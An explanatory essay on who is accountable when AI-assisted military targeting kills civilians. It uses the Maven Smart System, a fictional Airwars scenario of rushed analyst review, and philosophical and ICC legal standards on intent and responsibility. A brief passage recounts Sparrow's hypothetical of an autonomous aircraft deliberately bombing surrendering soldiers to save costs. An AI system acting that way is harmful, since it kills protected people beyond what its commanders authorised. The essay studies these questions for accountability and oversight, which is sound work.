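# Accountability for AI-enabled targeting: intention, awareness of subordinates and positive control

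## How does AI take part in a decision to strike, and who are the people involved?

Targeting means choosing what to attack and matching each target with a weapon or some other response. Armed forces now use artificial intelligence for much of this work. Software sorts through drone video, satellite images and intercepted messages, marks what look like enemy positions, and helps staff officers plan the attack. A person then approves the strike. When a strike kills people who should never have been targets, someone should answer for the deaths. That could be the analyst who accepted the software's suggestion, the commander who approved the strike, the crew who fired, or the people who built the system or maintained its data.

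Most AI targeting software consists of decision-support systems, which analyse data and propose targets or actions for a person to accept or reject. An autonomous weapon, by contrast, selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. Governments have been discussing autonomous weapons at the United Nations since 2013, but Dorsey (2025) notes in *Proportionality under Pressure* that those talks have left out decision-support systems. In Dorsey's view, people worry less about these systems because they assume a human reviewer will catch the software's mistakes.

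How much a reviewer can catch depends partly on their role in the process. Bode (2025), in *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, sets out the usual distinction. A person "in the loop" has to authorise each release of force, perhaps by choosing from a list of targets, so no attack takes place if they do nothing. A person "on the loop" supervises a system that can find and fire on targets by itself, and the attack goes ahead unless they stop it within a limited time. "Off the loop" means that nobody oversees the attack, as with an autonomous weapon. Bode warns that even a person in the loop can have no real control, approving whatever appears on the screen.

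### The Maven Smart System

The clearest public example of a decision-support system is the US military's Maven Smart System. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to bring AI to its fighting forces, which were collecting far more drone video than their analysts could watch. Google worked on it first but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, took over. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, "Maven" now refers to a whole programme, including models that recognise objects in imagery. The Maven Smart System is the platform on which soldiers see those models' output and act on it.

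Users see a map. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, described it in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* as "Google Earth for war", covered in white dots that show coordinates, elevation and whether something is friend or foe. In 2024 the version used by Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources. In one window, a user can select a target that the software has detected, compare the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or launcher that could reach it, order the strike and watch the effects. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, has said that this used to take eight or nine separate systems.

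Language models came later, and accounts differ on what they do. Palantir announced in November 2024 that it would bring Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. A former technology chief of the programme told Manson that such models help analysts interpret an adversary's intent, develop courses of action and find patterns in thousands of detections. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* calls Claude an add-on that makes the other modules easier to use and does not itself recommend targets. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, writes that commanders can use the combined system to generate lists of targets and rank them by strategic importance. The two accounts may be compatible if an officer asks the language model for a list and older software does the ranking. But if the language model does the ranking, it influences which targets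 people look at first, which is a much bigger role than Defense One describes.

Claude's use in Maven is ending. In 2026 Anthropic refused to drop its limits on domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon told its suppliers to remove the model. When CSIS wrote, it was unclear which company's model would replace Claude.

Use of Maven grew quickly during the war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026. A senior Pentagon official said in a talk that about 50,000 people used it in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). CSIS writes that Maven helped US forces strike over 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times what was possible before. The total reached 13,000 over the first 38 days, or roughly 340 a day.

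These figures measure how busy the system was but provide very little evidence of how well it worked. They don't show how many targets the software found first, and many targets were probably fixed sites that planners had listed before the war. Al-Monitor (2026) reports that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concludes that the degree of human oversight there "remains unclear".

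### One target, from sensor to strike

*Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain*, by Airwars, a group that records civilian deaths, tells a fictional story in which an army watches a town across its border and its software detects unmarked trucks at a disused community centre. This section follows that building as an example target and uses Maven and American procedure to fill in the steps.

The decision to strike begins before any sensor detects a target. The joint force commander, who leads the forces of all the services in an operation, first issues guidance on which kinds of target have priority, what criteria identify them, and which officers may approve them on the commander's behalf. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) lists this as the first of six phases, followed by developing targets, analysing the available capabilities, assigning forces, carrying out the mission and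 assessing the result. The U.S. Air Force's instruction *Support to Unit Level Targeting* (June 2026) still follows the same phases.

Next, the intelligence staff decide where to point the satellites and drones, and software scans the images for changes. In the story, it flags twelve sites in a month, including the community centre. Maven's computer-vision models then label the objects they recognise and put each in a yellow box on the user's screen. An analyst sees the image and the label, and can confirm or correct the label. The models can label an object as a truck, but they can't identify whose it is. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 raid by American special forces on the compound of the Islamic State's leader in Barisha, Syria. During the raid, Maven's software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor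 said that he and two friends, farm labourers, had been driving home. Both friends died. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm.

Few accuracy figures have been published, and the best-known ones are out of date. In tests reported in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for human analysts, and it did worse outside deserts. CSIS writes that Maven has improved dramatically since the exercises of that period. Ukraine's Ministry of Defence, in *What is the kill chain*, says that a different system identifies 70 percent of enemy equipment in real time. That figure is a detection rate, so it does not measure how often the software mistakes a harmless vehicle for a military one, an error that can kill civilians.

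Software then combines the detection with stored intelligence. For the United States, this includes the Defense Intelligence Agency's databases of possible targets and "no-strike" lists of places such as schools. In the Airwars story, a mobile phone enters the area around the community centre and sends a text, which a machine translates as including the words "launching soon". The system matches the phone to a man called Christo and scores him seven out of ten for likely membership of the opposing army, just enough to classify him as a member. The user can see the conclusion more easily than the quality of the data behind it. A dot based on an old database entry may look the same as one based on this morning's drone footage. Outdated records appear to have led to the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, on the first day of the war.

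In American practice, the commanders of the air, land and other components then nominate targets for a joint list, each with a folder of evidence. Intelligence agencies vet the folder, which must already contain at least a minimal entry on collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property, according to Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online*. For a planned target this can take a long time. The community centre would count as a target of opportunity, which the staff handle through "dynamic targeting", usually within the current 24 hours. This follows a shorter sequence: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess.

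Time is the main constraint on human review. In a fictional story that Airwars wrote as a warning, an analyst has three minutes to review the evidence on Christo. It includes social media posts with machine-translated captions, a chart of his contacts, and camera records that place him near a military base. Nobody is available to check the translation, so the analyst has to trust it. As time runs out, the analyst skips the rest of the evidence and confirms the score. A drone then films four people loading crates. The software labels them as men of military age based on their size and gait, and the analyst recommends a strike before the trucks leave. The story isn't evidence of how often reviews go this way, but it shows how a person in the loop can look at real evidence and add almost nothing. The underlying tendency to accept a machine's output despite evidence against it is called automation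 bias.

Specialists called targeteers then measure the exact coordinates, choose a weapon to achieve the desired effect, and estimate the harm to civilians. Maven ranks the aircraft and launchers that could do the job, and RUSI lists collateral damage estimates among the tasks for which such platforms offer AI tools. The fifth level of the estimate is a forecast of casualties. Training slides from a society of military lawyers, ISMLLW (2018), show a sample target, a headquarters, with the entry "D:250, N:12", which seems to mean 250 expected casualties by day and 12 by night. The same slide restricts the attack to night-time, so the estimate served its purpose by changing the plan. Dorsey fears that the number will replace judgement, especially where a force sets a cut-off for acceptable civilian deaths in advance and software reports whether a strike falls below it.

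A military lawyer, called a staff judge advocate in the US, advises on the law of war and on the rules of engagement, which are the force's own orders about when it may fire, but does not decide whether to strike. Other staff advise on civilians and protected sites. Both rely on the target folder, so if it wrongly describes a community centre as a weapons store, their advice will be based on that error.

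A commander with the authority to order that particular strike, whom the Air Force calls the target engagement authority, must approve it. If targeteers in a flying unit change the weapon that a higher headquarters chose, this officer has to validate the change before the mission. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) notes that Maven also helps to move approvals through the chain of command. The approving commander usually sees a summary and a recommendation, several steps away from the raw data. Sandboxx's *Maven AI, which is revolutionizing how the US military engages targets* reports that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands Central Command, insisted in March 2026 that humans always make the final decision to engage. The Iran strikes therefore had a human in the loop, according to the American account, but it is unclear from that account how long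 each decision took and what the commander could check.

The weapon's crew receive a tasking order and a mission folder. Pilots may see the target through their own sensors and notice that something is wrong, but a crew that fires a cruise missile at coordinates will not. Afterwards, analysts review the weapon system's video and judge whether the strike worked. According to Klare, Maven can process the damage reports and produce new target lists within minutes. A count of destroyed buildings won't reveal that the crates held flour, so people will learn this only if someone looks for it.

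Fewer people now do this work. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a US Army corps using Maven needed about 20 people to match the output of the most efficient targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000. Each of the 20 contributes to far more strikes and has fewer colleagues to notice a mistake.

### Duties, and who answers for them

The law of armed conflict imposes three duties on every attack: distinction, proportionality and precaution. Their main written source is the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions (1977), which defines attacks as acts of violence against an adversary, whether in offence or defence. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts the basic duties as binding. Distinction requires attackers to tell military objectives from civilians and civilian objects. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) notes that an attack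 with no specific military objective is indiscriminate and so unlawful. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". Precaution requires commanders to do what is feasible before an attack to verify the target and keep civilian harm low.

The proportionality rule depends on what the attacker could expect at the time. A strike that kills many civilians may therefore have been lawful when a commander ordered it, while a reckless strike may have been unlawful even if it killed nobody. This is why what each person could see matters so much. For the community centre, distinction depends on the labels and Christo's score, proportionality on the casualty estimate, and precaution on whether only three minutes were really available.

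According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), the states in the UN weapons talks have affirmed that accountability cannot pass to machines and that weapon systems must operate within a responsible human chain of command. This position leaves open how to divide accountability among the people involved.

Accountability, moral responsibility and criminal liability are different things. Accountability means being answerable for a decision to someone who can demand reasons and impose consequences, whether criminal, disciplinary or political. Moral responsibility means deserving blame or praise for an outcome, whatever the law says. Criminal liability is the narrowest of the three, because a court can punish a person only after proof of the conduct and the mental state that define a crime. Suppose the strike goes ahead and the crates did hold flour. The analyst may deserve some blame for skipping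 the evidence, and the commander may have to explain the three-minute limit to an inquiry, even if neither is guilty of a war crime.

In law and ethics, three factors distinguish such cases. One is the mental element, meaning what each person intended or knew, or what risk they consciously took. An analyst who trusted the translation is judged differently from one who suspected it was wrong and went ahead anyway.

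Awareness of subordinates concerns commanders and has two senses that are easily confused, though a commander can meet one and fail the other. Commanders must know what their subordinates are doing, for example that they confirm nearly every score in under three minutes. Commanders must also make sure that subordinates know their obligations and the limits of their tools, for example that the translation software handles the local dialect badly.

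Positive control measures are steps a person must actively take, or limits set in advance, so that force is used only as the commander intends. Examples include requiring a second analyst's signature and a rule against striking a former public building without fresh imagery. Some measures come long before the strike. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) describes growing agreement that people can exercise the necessary judgement before a system is deployed. If that is right, the officers who set the threshold for Christo's classification at seven made part of the decision to strike, months before anyone had heard of him.

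## When is a person morally responsible for a killing that a machine helped to bring about?

Most philosophers hold that people are responsible for what they do only if they have control and knowledge. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes a responsible person as one who knows the particular facts surrounding an action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives based on those facts. Devitt (2022), in *Bad, mad, and cooked*, divides control into the freedom to decide and the capacity to act on the decision. An analyst who is free to object, but whose objection can't reach the pilots in time, has the freedom to decide but not the capacity to act.

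Both conditions, control and knowledge, come in degrees. The analyst in the Airwars story has some control, since rejecting Christo's score would probably stop the strike, but knows little about how far to trust the translation behind it. Devitt argues that poorly informed people are not blameworthy unless their own actions kept them from learning more. On this view, the analyst has a good excuse for trusting the translation but a weaker one for skipping the rest of the evidence. It also suggests that whoever set the three-minute limit may be partly to blame, because the limit kept the analyst from learning more.

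### What intention adds

People can stand in very different relations to the same death. A commander who bombs a building in order to kill the civilians inside aims at their deaths. If the target is an arms store and the commander knows that the family next door will die, the commander foresees those deaths without aiming at them. A commander who knows that the family might be at home, and fires without checking, risks their deaths. One who never thinks about the neighbours is negligent. (Criminal law has its own versions of these categories.)

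The doctrine of double effect distinguishes between aiming at a harm and foreseeing it. It holds that a harm that would be wrong to aim at may be permissible as a side effect if it is proportionate to the good achieved. A rough test of whether a plan aims at people's deaths is whether it would fail if they survived. A plan to terrorise a town by killing its residents would fail, but a plan to destroy an arms store would still succeed if the people nearby survived.

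Some critics argue that this reasoning fails once software selects the target, because software can't intend anything. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare*, answers that a rifle doesn't intend anything either, and that the intention has always belonged to the person who authorises force. This seems right for bystanders, but it doesn't settle cases of misidentification. If the crates at the community centre hold flour, the commander still aimed at the four people loading them, in the false belief that they were fighters, so their deaths were not a side effect. Whether the commander deserves blame then depends on how that belief came about and how hard it would have been to check. Filler also criticises how commanders form their beliefs, comparing unquestioning trust in an algorithm to ordering fire on an unverified report. When commanders use decision-support systems,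 blame will usually depend more on knowledge than on intention.

### Voluntary, intentional and informed

In 2019 the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advised the Pentagon, tried to say what commanders and operators need before they can be responsible for using AI. In its *DIB AI Principles supporting document*, the Board borrowed a test from theories of consent, which requires the use of a system to be "voluntary, intentional, and informed". The test comes from the text explaining the Board's short list of principles, and the Pentagon adopted that list in 2020. The test can be applied to a commander who deploys a targeting system that keeps learning in the field and that nobody, including its makers, fully understands.

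When a commander orders operators to use a system, the Board considers the use voluntary because the commander chose it. The operators' lack of choice therefore moves responsibility up to the commander. By the same reasoning, if a higher headquarters has made the system the only way to nominate targets and expects hundreds of targets a day, the people who removed the alternatives are partly responsible. A commander who can refuse a particular strike is still partly responsible.

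The Board uses *intentional* to mean that the decision is not accidental or arbitrary. Almost any commander will meet this part of the test, because it concerns the use of the system and not the result. Someone can deliberately switch on a system without intending to hit the school that it later proposes as a target.

The hard condition to meet is that the person be *informed*. Chris Jenks, a law professor writing in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* (2022), calls it unrealistic to expect all commanders to understand how AI systems work. He describes a weapon that adds to its library of targets while it loiters, after the lawyers have finished reviewing it. An enemy could use ruses to corrupt what it learns. Some unpredictability may even be welcome, since a predictable force is easier to counter. Other people have also built tolerances for risk into the system before it reaches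 the commander, who might not share them.

The requirement looks more realistic if "informed" means knowing a system's record rather than its inner workings. Gunners don't need to derive the equations of ballistics, but they need to know how widely their shells scatter at a given range. Likewise, a commander needs to know how often the software mislabels vehicles in this terrain and against this enemy. One overall accuracy figure is not enough, as Maven's weaker results outside deserts show. If the system keeps learning, even a good figure goes out of date. Commanders also learn about a system's faults by using it. Jenks imagines a commander who sends an AI platform out again after it has mistaken a school for a command post. The first strike may be an honest mistake, but the commander knows about the problem when sending the platform out again.

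A deeper problem with borrowing from consent is that it could reward commanders for not asking questions. An uninformed patient's consent is void, so the patient isn't bound by it. If the same rule applied to commanders, those who knew least would be the least responsible. But a commander is more like the surgeon than the patient, and a surgeon who operates with a device they don't understand has already done something wrong by operating. Filler similarly holds that it is unethical to use a system in a setting where nobody can reliably understand it, and that the chain of command that authorised it is culpable. On this view, a commander who fails the test is still to blame, but for deciding to deploy the system rather than for the strike.

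Filler also thinks that commanders can be at fault for refusing AI. If a tightly constrained but less proven system would have spared civilians, a commander who picks the familiar method accepts avoidable harm. Responsibility therefore depends on what people know about the harm with and without the system, as well as on how fully they understand the system itself.

### The responsibility gap

Now suppose that everyone takes care. The makers test the system, the commander studies the results, and it kills the wrong people anyway. Matthias and the philosopher Robert Sparrow argue that there may be nobody to blame. Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculated that guarding prisoners would cost too much. A human who did this would face a war crimes charge. Put together, the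 argument goes:

1. People are responsible for a death only if they had enough control over it and knew enough about what they were doing.
2. The designers of a learning machine can't predict or control what it does once it has learned from its surroundings.
3. The commander who sends it out can't either.
4. The machine itself can't be morally responsible.
5. In a just war, it must normally be possible to hold someone responsible for each death.
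6. So it is wrong to fight with such machines.

Matthias makes the argument about designers and operators but doesn't call for a ban. He thinks society can't do without learning machines and will have to adapt its morals and laws. With an ordinary machine, he argues, the manufacturer specifies what it will do and transfers control to the operator through the manual. The operator is responsible for the results if the machine works as specified, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. Responsibility can't be divided this way when the machine changes its own rules during use. A neural network stores what it has learned in many numbers that nobody can read directly, and a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors.

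Matthias anticipates the objection that people at least know the error rate. He replies that knowing 97 percent of lifts work close to their best wouldn't rule out errors or settle who is responsible for them.

Sparrow adds that manufacturers who openly disclose a weapon's limits pass the risk to whoever deploys it. He accepts that a commander is responsible for a weapon that is merely unpredictable, just as an artillery officer is responsible for shells that land off target. He thinks the comparison fails for a machine that chooses its own targets, because the commander's orders influence what it does without determining it. Holding the machine itself responsible would imply that punishing it makes sense, and it is hard to imagine a machine suffering in a way that people would find morally compelling. The premise about just war rests on respect, since killing people when nobody can answer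 for it treats them "like vermin", and their relatives deserve to know who was responsible and why.

Sparrow concedes that human approval of each attack avoids the problem for a while, though he expects the speed of combat to push people out of the decision. All this concerns autonomous weapons, but he also raises a version that applies to decision-support systems. A fighter pilot sees icons that AI has marked as friend or foe, and fires at one that turns out to be wrong. Sparrow leaves open whether we can still hold the pilot responsible. The pilot has control, because nothing happens unless the pilot fires, but lacks knowledge. So a wrong icon creates a gap in responsibility only if neither the pilot nor anyone who built, tested or supplied the display could reasonably have known better.

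*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), a study of people working with swarms of machines, distinguishes between cases where nobody deserves blame, where nobody can explain a decision, and where nobody is aware, able and motivated enough to prevent the harm. The last problem begins before anyone dies, and an army can fix it in advance by giving someone a preventive task, such as checking machine translations.

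### Replies to the argument

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, reject the premise that the commander escapes responsibility. They compare nearly autonomous robots to child soldiers. A child may be too young to be fully responsible, but Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, and his adult lieutenants are clearly responsible for killings by the children whom the group abducted and armed in central Africa. Giving a lethal task to someone who isn't competent to perform it is negligent, even if the task is permissible and the person is nearly competent.

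This is a strong reply to Sparrow, but Simpson and Müller agree that it doesn't identify someone to blame for every death. They compare military robots to bridges, which engineers build to a required level of reliability. If a bridge marked for five tons collapses because someone drives a seven-ton truck over it, the driver is to blame. If it collapses because the builder put too much sand in the concrete, the builder is to blame. If a flood expected once in 300 years sweeps it away, nobody is. They divide responsibility for robots similarly: public authorities set the standard, engineers meet it, and commanders stay within the stated conditions of use. Suppose the standard allows a robot to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants. If everyone has done their part, nobody is to blame for that civilian's death.

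Simpson and Müller reject Sparrow's premise that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death. They argue instead that the risk must be fair, which means the robots must expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and to as little as is technologically feasible.

For AI targeting, that comparison has to cover a whole campaign. If software halved the rate of mistaken strikes but allowed ten times as many strikes, there would be five times as many mistakes. A shorter war might make up for this, but someone would have to show that it did. With so few published error rates, outsiders can't tell whether current systems meet that standard.

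Another reply to the argument depends on what commanders control. Suppose a commander controls an outcome if it would reliably happen given the order and would not happen without it. A commander who sends a machine to patrol a region then controls whether everyone there is at risk of being bombed, though not whether the machine bombs a particular bakery. This answers Matthias's point about the lifts. The owner can't tell from the statistics which lift will fail, but can tell what risk the passengers are taking, and can be responsible for imposing it.

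On this view, the commander is responsible for the gamble and not, strictly speaking, for the death. Two commanders who took the same gamble would deserve the same blame, even if only one of them killed anybody. Many people will find that hard to accept. The commander who killed someone would still owe the victims' families an explanation and perhaps an apology, so the two can be equally blameworthy but differ in accountability.

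Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, define control by two conditions, tracking and tracing, neither of which requires a person to steer the machine at the moment of the attack. Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. For example, it reports children at a target if, and only if, they are present. Tracing means that the outcome can always be traced back to at least one person along the chain of design and operation. That person must be able to understand what the system can really do and accept that others may blame them, rather than the machine, for its effects.

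The system in the Airwars story does badly on tracking, because the words "launching soon" would have counted towards Christo's score even if he had been launching a shop. The outcome can be traced to the officers who set the threshold at seven, but they are responsible only if they understood, or should have understood, how often that threshold would give a wrong result. Santoni de Sio and Van den Hoven therefore show how designers could prevent a responsibility gap, but not that existing systems have none. If a system fails their conditions, their account supports something close to Sparrow's conclusion for that system.

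Others focus on the institution. Schulzke (2013), in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, argues that the military chain of command already distributes responsibility and can do so for autonomous weapons. Filler goes further, arguing that any accountability gap results from an institution's deliberate or negligent choice. He worries that leaders will use AI as a "moral car wash", with layers of computation and confidence scores making violence feel technically authorised rather than their own. He also warns against treating records as accountability, because logs can show how a system reached its output but a person must still answer for acting on it.

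Filler's main example is the captain of a US Navy ship, who loses command after a negligent collision even if she was asleep at the time. This shows that an institution can always make someone accountable. A senior officer could likewise promise in advance to answer for whatever a system does. But neither arrangement makes the person blameworthy, and Matthias and Sparrow were asking about blame. An army could make someone formally accountable for every killing and still punish people who did nothing wrong.

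These replies still leave a gap in responsibility for deaths that no reasonable care would have prevented. It is less clear that AI makes this gap different from the one in ordinary combat. Jenks points out that investigations of ordinary combat often fail to establish who was responsible, and that the law tolerates this when humans make the mistakes. He asks why a human's misidentification of a school should count as reasonable if the same error by a machine would not. One possible answer is that a software flaw, unlike a single mistake by a pilot, can recur in every strike that uses the software. If so, there is more reason to look for flaws in advance, and more people are to blame if nobody does.

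### Bad, mad and cooked apples

Devitt examines how people come to lack control and knowledge. The political scientist Neta Crawford observed that militaries tend to attribute excessive civilian deaths to individuals, whether "bad apples", who kill civilians deliberately, or "mad apples", who can no longer make sound decisions in war. Devitt adds "cooked apples", conscientious people whose organisation puts them in a position where they can't decide well, and who then take the blame or torment themselves.

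Bad apples normally meet every condition for blame. AI may help, hide or expose them, but it doesn't change their responsibility. Mad apples have a partial or complete excuse, depending on how much capacity they have left. Crawford warns that blaming soldiers for snapping overlooks how the institution shaped them. With cooked apples, much of the blame should move to the people who create, deploy and maintain the decision system. Devitt expects the operator to be blamed instead, because the public wants someone to punish and the operator is the easiest person to find. The researcher Madeleine Elish calls the operator's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

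Devitt's main example is a civilian case, in which an Uber test car in self-driving mode killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Arizona. The software kept reclassifying her as different objects and sounded an alert only 0.2 seconds before impact. Uber had turned down the safety settings because they distracted the drivers, and the year before it had cut the crew of each car from two people to one. The driver was looking at her phone. She, not Uber, was held criminally liable. Devitt accepts that she could have prevented the death by watching the road, so being "cooked" doesn't make a person innocent. But researchers have known since the 1940s that attention lapses during long periods of monitoring, so a company that relies on unbroken attention should expect it to fail.

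Crawford's distinction between kinds of collateral damage may be even more useful for targeting. She separates genuine accidents from systemic harm, caused by an organisation's rules, procedures and training, and from harm that commanders foresee and accept as militarily necessary. Suppose a threshold of seven wrongly classifies a steady share of farm labourers as fighters. Each death will look like an accident to the analyst who handled the case, but together the deaths are the predictable result of a policy, and the people who set or kept the threshold are the ones to question.

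Devitt's military example is an American aircraft's attack on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, which killed 42 people. The army disciplined 12 of the 16 personnel involved, and the charity never learned who in the chain of command was ultimately responsible. Devitt describes this as a failure to take responsibility at higher levels, but the case is more mixed because those disciplined included a general. Still, the measures dealt with individuals rather than the system they worked in.

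Devitt's account assumes that organisations themselves bear moral responsibility, which is a weak point. Critics object that an organisation can't feel guilt or shame. If they are right, blaming the army only moves the responsibility gap from individuals to the organisation, unless someone can name the officers and officials who made the bad choices.

Devitt would like armies to look for these problems before deployment, by asking operators in exercises when they felt responsible, free to apply their own judgement, and able to decide. The answers could reveal a badly designed process, but they can't establish who is responsible, because operators may feel less or more responsible than they are. Some become detached, and others suffer moral injury, lasting distress at having violated their own values, over deaths they could hardly have prevented. *Don't blame me* (2026) describes an experiment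 in which a support system restricted the interventions open to people overseeing an AI. Participants' judgements of how responsible the AI and its developer were did not change between conditions. So an army can't assume that taking options away from its operators will make them see the developer as more responsible.

How far a bad system excuses its operator is still disputed. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) argues that a commander who approves a targeting algorithm has a personal duty to step back and reflect, and that engineers whose company's algorithm is used against civilians must resist or blow the whistle. Devitt also wants personnel to report systems that magnify harm. These duties depend on what a person could have noticed. An analyst on a first shift may have no way of knowing that the translations are unreliable, but one who has seen them fail for weeks and told nobody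 can't use that excuse.

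## What must a person have intended or known to be guilty of a war crime?

An analyst who has watched translation software fail for weeks and told nobody may deserve blame for the next wrong strike, but that doesn't make the analyst a war criminal. To convict someone of a war crime, a prosecutor has to prove a particular state of mind, and in most mistaken strikes nobody had it. This is true whether the accused ordered the strike, approved it or fired the weapon. (Commanders can also be liable for their subordinates' crimes, under separate rules.)

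### Attacking civilians and disproportionate attack

The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries people under a 1998 treaty, the Rome Statute. It can normally hear a case if the crime took place in a member state or if the accused is a national of one. The United States and Israel are not members, so their forces mostly answer to their own courts.

Article 8 of the Statute lists the war crimes, and two of them fit most bad strikes. One is intentionally directing attacks against civilians. The other is launching an attack in the knowledge that it will do clearly excessive harm to civilians, usually called a disproportionate attack. The International Criminal Court's *Elements of Crimes*, a companion document for the judges, sets out what a prosecutor must prove for attacking civilians:

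1. The accused directed an attack.
2. The object of the attack was a civilian population, or individual civilians who were taking no direct part in the fighting.
3. The accused intended those civilians to be the object of the attack.

The prosecutor must also link the attack to an armed conflict, but needn't show that anybody died. Parallel crimes, which also require intention, cover attacks on civilian objects, and on schools and hospitals that are not military objectives.

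Mistaken strikes usually fall outside the crime because the third element, the intent to attack civilians, is missing. Suppose the crates at the community centre held flour. The commander directed an attack whose object was in fact four civilians, but intended to attack fighters. Article 32 of the Statute excuses a mistake of fact if it negates the mental element of the crime, as this one does.

National laws generally treat a person who kills X in the belief that he is Y as an intentional killer, at least if the law values X and Y equally (Greipl, 2023, *Data-driven Learning Systems and the Commission of International Crimes*). The law of war doesn't protect fighters and civilians equally, so a person who kills a civilian in the belief that he is a fighter may not be guilty of a war crime.

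A mistake about the law is usually no excuse. For example, an analyst might know that Christo's score is based on two phone calls to a soldier, and wrongly believe that two calls make a man a lawful target. Article 32 excuses this mistake of law only if it negates the mental element. Targeting software can make mistakes of fact and law hard to separate, because a label such as "member of the opposing army" combines facts about a phone with a legal conclusion about its owner.

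To be guilty of launching a disproportionate attack, a person must have known that it would do "clearly excessive" harm to civilians compared with the "overall military advantage" expected from it. The words "clearly" and "overall" do not appear in the ordinary proportionality rule of the First Additional Protocol, so an attack can break that rule without being a crime at the ICC. The word "overall" also allows the accused to count advantages at other times and places, as long as they were foreseeable.

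A footnote in the *Elements* makes conviction harder still, because it requires the accused to have made the value judgement personally. An accused who knew that 12 civilians would probably die must also have judged that 12 was clearly too many for what the attack would achieve. This requirement is hard to apply when software reports whether a strike falls below a preset limit on civilian deaths, since an officer who relies on the limit may never make any judgement. An officer who simply denies having made the judgement could still be convicted, because judges can infer intent and knowledge from the circumstances, according to the general introduction in the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library's *Elements of Crimes*.

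The Statute lists attacking civilians as a crime in internal conflicts, such as a government's war against insurgents, but does not list disproportionate attack. In such a war, a commander who correctly identifies an insurgent and knowingly kills far too many bystanders in the attack has not committed the crime of disproportionate attack under the Statute.

### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence

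Article 30 of the Rome Statute sets the mental element as "intent and knowledge" unless the Statute provides otherwise. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events".

Criminal lawyers usually distinguish four states of mind. A person who acts with purpose wants the result, even if success is unlikely, like a poor shot who fires at a civilian from far away. A person who acts with knowledge doesn't want the result but is practically certain it will happen. A reckless person sees a substantial and unjustified risk and goes ahead anyway. A negligent person fails to notice a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed.

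Article 30 covers people who act with purpose but not those who are merely negligent. The difficult question is how certain a person between these two must have been that a crime would result. Greipl traces how the ICC changed its answer. In 2007, in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, pre-trial judges held that it was enough for a person to know that a crime might result and accept that outcome. Two years later, in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, other judges rejected this test and required "virtual certainty". Later rulings in Lubanga's case adopted the stricter test. In 2014, judges in the case of Germain Katanga explained it as meaning that the person could hardly imagine the consequence not happening.

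Most scholars agree with the stricter test, while a minority think Article 30 covers some conscious risk-taking. The minority reading seems hard to defend from the text, because "will occur" doesn't naturally mean "may occur" and Article 22 requires judges to resolve ambiguities in favour of the accused.

The standard for the crime of attacking civilians may be higher still. Bo's *Countering the "Humans vs. AWS" Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (AWS are autonomous weapon systems) cites a 2008 ICC decision for the view that war crimes in the conduct of hostilities require direct intent. Direct intent usually means purpose. If it does here, a commander who is practically certain of hitting civilians, without aiming to, might escape conviction for this crime.

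Some scholars read Article 30 of the Statute as requiring both intent *and* knowledge of the result, but most reject this reading, which could protect a deliberate killer. Greipl imagines a soldier who sends a learning weapon to kill a wounded enemy, which is a war crime. Under the strict reading, the soldier could argue that the weapon was too unpredictable for anyone to know what it would do. The soldier's uncertainty matters more if the weapon kills a different wounded man, a case for which the Statute has no rule. English and Italian law would transfer the intention to the actual victim, while the prevailing German view would treat the case as attempted killing of the intended victim and negligent killing of the actual one.

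### The Galić standard

The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) used a lower standard. Stanislav Galić commanded the Bosnian Serb corps around Sarajevo from 1992 to 1994, while its snipers and artillery killed and wounded thousands of civilians. In *The Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galic* (2003), the judges held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, though not negligently. They relied on the First Additional Protocol, which makes it a grave breach to wilfully make civilians the object of attack, and on the Red Cross commentary to it.

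Doubt about a target does not by itself make an attack criminal. The judges also required proof that the attacker knew the victims were civilians. Where their status was in doubt, the prosecution had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the target was a combatant. A commander who accepts a target from a system that is right nine times out of ten could probably defend the belief that the target was a combatant, if nothing else in the file contradicted it. That belief would be much harder to defend if the system were right only four times out of ten.

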